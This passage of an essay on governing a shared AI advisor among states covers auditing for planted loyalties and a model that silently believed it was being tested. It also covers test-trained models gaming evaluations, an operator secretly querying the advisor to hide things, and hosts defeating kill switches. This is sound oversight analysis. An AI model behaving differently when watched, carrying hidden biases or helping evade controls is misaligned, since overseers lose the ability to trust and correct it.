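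Auditors may do better in future, since the agent in these tests ran on a small model from 2025. Researchers are also improving tools that look inside a model. In AuditBench, such tools did worse than the best prompting tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system trained to describe a model's internal states in words. Auditing agents with this system outperformed those without it and could succeed even without the training data. The system also revealed that a version of Claude sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, which matters because a disloyal advisor might behave well only during inspections. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found hidden behaviours by comparing a retrained model's individual neurons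 with those of the original. Both methods need access to the inside of the model, which an operator might refuse by saying it must protect the weights from theft.

More capable models may be harder to audit. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so auditors who read what it writes may catch less. According to *Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, even optimists expect monitoring and control to fail once people cannot recognize malicious behaviour when someone points it out. The essay says it is plausible that this will happen before AI is broadly superhuman, but that nobody knows when.

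Members could try to train the advisor to be impartial, but they could not be sure that the training would carry over to new situations. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about badly behaved AIs. The effects tended to disappear after later training in reasoning, and did not carry over to realistic conversations and tasks. Documents about well-behaved AIs also made little difference there. Saboteurs face the same difficulty. Lamerton and Roger found that the loyalty they planted in a model appeared less reliably in unfamiliar conversations.

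Training can also make a test unreliable. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that training a model on scenarios like those in a test improved its behaviour on the test but not in separate audits, and that teaching it the reasons for good behaviour generalized better. So if an operator trained the advisor on the members' impartiality test, a good score would be weak evidence of impartiality. Members would have to keep some of their tests secret from the operator.

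### When future cooperation is not enough

In the restraint inequality that illustrated Stone's theory, the dominant member gave up any gain of up to 90 when the others' cooperation was worth V = 10 per period and δ, the weight on the next period, was 0.9. Now suppose that one secret answer is worth 500, a figure assumed here to represent a large and lasting advantage. The member would take the answer and lose the others' cooperation, since it would still be 410 better off. To prevent this, V would have to rise to almost 56, or δ to just above 0.98.

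The answer might also lower the limit, because a state that had learned how to replace its partners' chips and researchers would need those partners less. If V fell to 1, the limit would fall to 9. The inequality also assumes that the other members discover the abuse. If they had a 22 percent chance of discovering it, about the auditors' success rate on the hardest models in AuditBench, the expected loss would be about 20 instead of 90.

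The bargain can hold if rivals are close behind. Suppose the answer gives its owner an advantage worth 50 in each period. If the advantage lasts forever, its present value is 50/(1−0.9) = 500. If rivals catch up after one period, it is worth only 50, and the member holds back. If they take two periods, it is worth 50 + 45 = 95, just over the limit. The bargain can also hold if the advantage in each period is small. An advantage of 8 per period is worth only 80 even if it lasts forever, so the member would do better to keep its partners.

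This is a problem for proposals to give a joint project a monopoly. Forethought wants at least a temporary one, so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. That is a serious reason, but a monopoly also removes the rivals whose progress would limit the gain from abuse. The United States would still depend on Dutch and Asian companies for chips and the machines that make them. Forethought argues that the United States needs its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, when European governments considered threatening to build a rival system and realized that they couldn't. This dependence raises V and will restrain the United States as long as the advisor cannot help it do without those companies.

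### Votes and operators

A double majority would stop a dominant member from openly passing a rule that gave its friends fuller answers. But that member could try to trade answers, which take almost no effort to copy, for the missing votes. A voting rule also does not affect what the operator does without a vote, so it would matter only if members had proof that the machines were running exactly the model and instructions they had approved. A digital fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, could reveal a substituted model, but only if members could trust the machine that reported it. It would not reveal a bias that was already there when they voted.

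A cap on votes limits how large one member's share can grow. Intelsat's 40 percent cap worked for years, but in 1984 the United States used its control of the largest market to override the other members. With a shared advisor, the equivalent would be control of the chips. If a member with 40 percent of the votes hosted most of the machines, it could win arguments by threatening to switch them off. A cap would therefore work only if the other members had enough computing power to run the advisor without that member. Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one, so they might be able to run the current version. Training its successor would be harder, since the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power.

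An independent operator, with staff from many countries and a head serving a single term, would be harder for one government to instruct. The record supports this, since judges at the International Criminal Court have continued cases that the United States wanted to stop. It also suggests that the government would likely respond by putting pressure on the operator's funding, suppliers and bank accounts.

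The operator would be a new danger. A WTO judge could not use a ruling to become powerful, but an operator with private access to a superhuman advisor could ask it how to hide things from the members and keep its job. Lall's finding that organizations perform better when staff are independent in practice does not cover staff who control something so useful to themselves. Members would need logs that record every question, including the operator's own, and that the operator could not alter. They would also need inspectors with access to the weights and training data, and those inspectors could steal the model.

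### Automatic rules, keys and switches

An automatic rule could reverse the default, so that the advisor answered a question unless a large majority of members objected. It could also send every log to all members without anyone's permission. No single member could then block another's questions, just as Russia and China could not stop the sanctions on Iran from returning. But some questions are too dangerous to answer by default, so the rule would need exceptions, and someone would have to be appointed to apply them. A dominant member would concentrate on those appointments, as the United States did at the WTO.

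Members could avoid most exceptions by removing dangerous knowledge from the advisor. Present methods do not seem able to do this reliably. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. An operator might be able to recover that knowledge for its own use while every other member still received refusals.

Splitting the decryption key among the founders protects a model in storage. If decrypting the weights takes six of the nine founders, a state that seizes the disks can't read them. But the machines have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the machines could then copy them. The company that trained the model might also have kept an earlier copy. Split keys would therefore prevent a seizure only if the weights were never readable outside tamper-resistant chips, starting from the first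 day of training. Forethought includes the keys only "if technically feasible". Even if they were feasible, they would not stop the operator from secretly asking the model questions once the founders had unlocked it for ordinary use.

Shut-down switches could end a seizure that members had noticed. A switch that fires on command is weak because the host could cut the cable that carries the signal. Machines that shut down when messages from other countries stop arriving would avoid this weakness, but the host could still replace the chips that check for messages or move a stolen copy of the advisor to other machines. It would have physical possession, plenty of time and possibly the advisor's help. No existing hardware has faced an attacker like that. A switch also cannot take back an answer that the host already has, so it reduces later gains but not the gain from a single answer worth 500.

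The defences are weakest against secret use by whoever runs the machines. A different remedy would be to let several members run identical copies of the approved model on their own territory. No operator could then give the others worse answers without their noticing, and any state that learned something valuable could expect its rivals to learn it soon. But each copy would be another target for thieves, and members would lose most of their control over dangerous questions. The design also would not correct a bias that all the copies share, and no organization in the record has tried anything close to it.

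### What an open advisor could do for weaker members

An advisor that all members could use might also make existing organizations harder to capture. Kuziemko and Werker had to assemble 56 years of aid data to show that payments rose when a country joined the Security Council. An advisor could make the same comparison every month, for every donor and every organization. If members gave it the internal data, it could also recalculate the debt ratings that IMF and World Bank staff had changed, as Lang and Presbitero did, and examine why the changes favoured certain countries. Publicity would matter most where a favour is valuable partly because it is secret. If the dirty-work hypothesis is right, a monthly list of suspicious loans would make the World Bank a less attractive channel for favours.

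Small states would probably gain more from expert advice than large ones, because they have fewer experts now. With a good advisor, an African government that shares its IMF director with many others could compare a proposed loan programme with similar ones and object to conditions its neighbours had avoided. A government joining a new organization could also check the draft treaty for hidden majorities, such as the one Forethought's draft text could give the United States.

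These benefits are also inferences, and some could have the opposite effect. An elected member of the Security Council that knew exactly what its vote was worth might charge more for it. Large states would use the same advisor to prepare for each negotiation. Exposure also has little effect on a government that makes its deals openly, as the United States did when Trump tied support for Argentina to Javier Milei's success in an election.

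The one real strength of the hopeful uses is that people can check the results without trusting the advisor. If the advisor reports that a country's loans doubled during the country's term on the Council, any economist can look up the loans. Members could therefore use even a possibly biased advisor to look for vote-buying, although it might leave out cases that embarrassed its operator. Advice on whether to sign an arms treaty or how to respond to a rival's new weapon is much harder to check, and a state might discover the bias only after acting on the advice.
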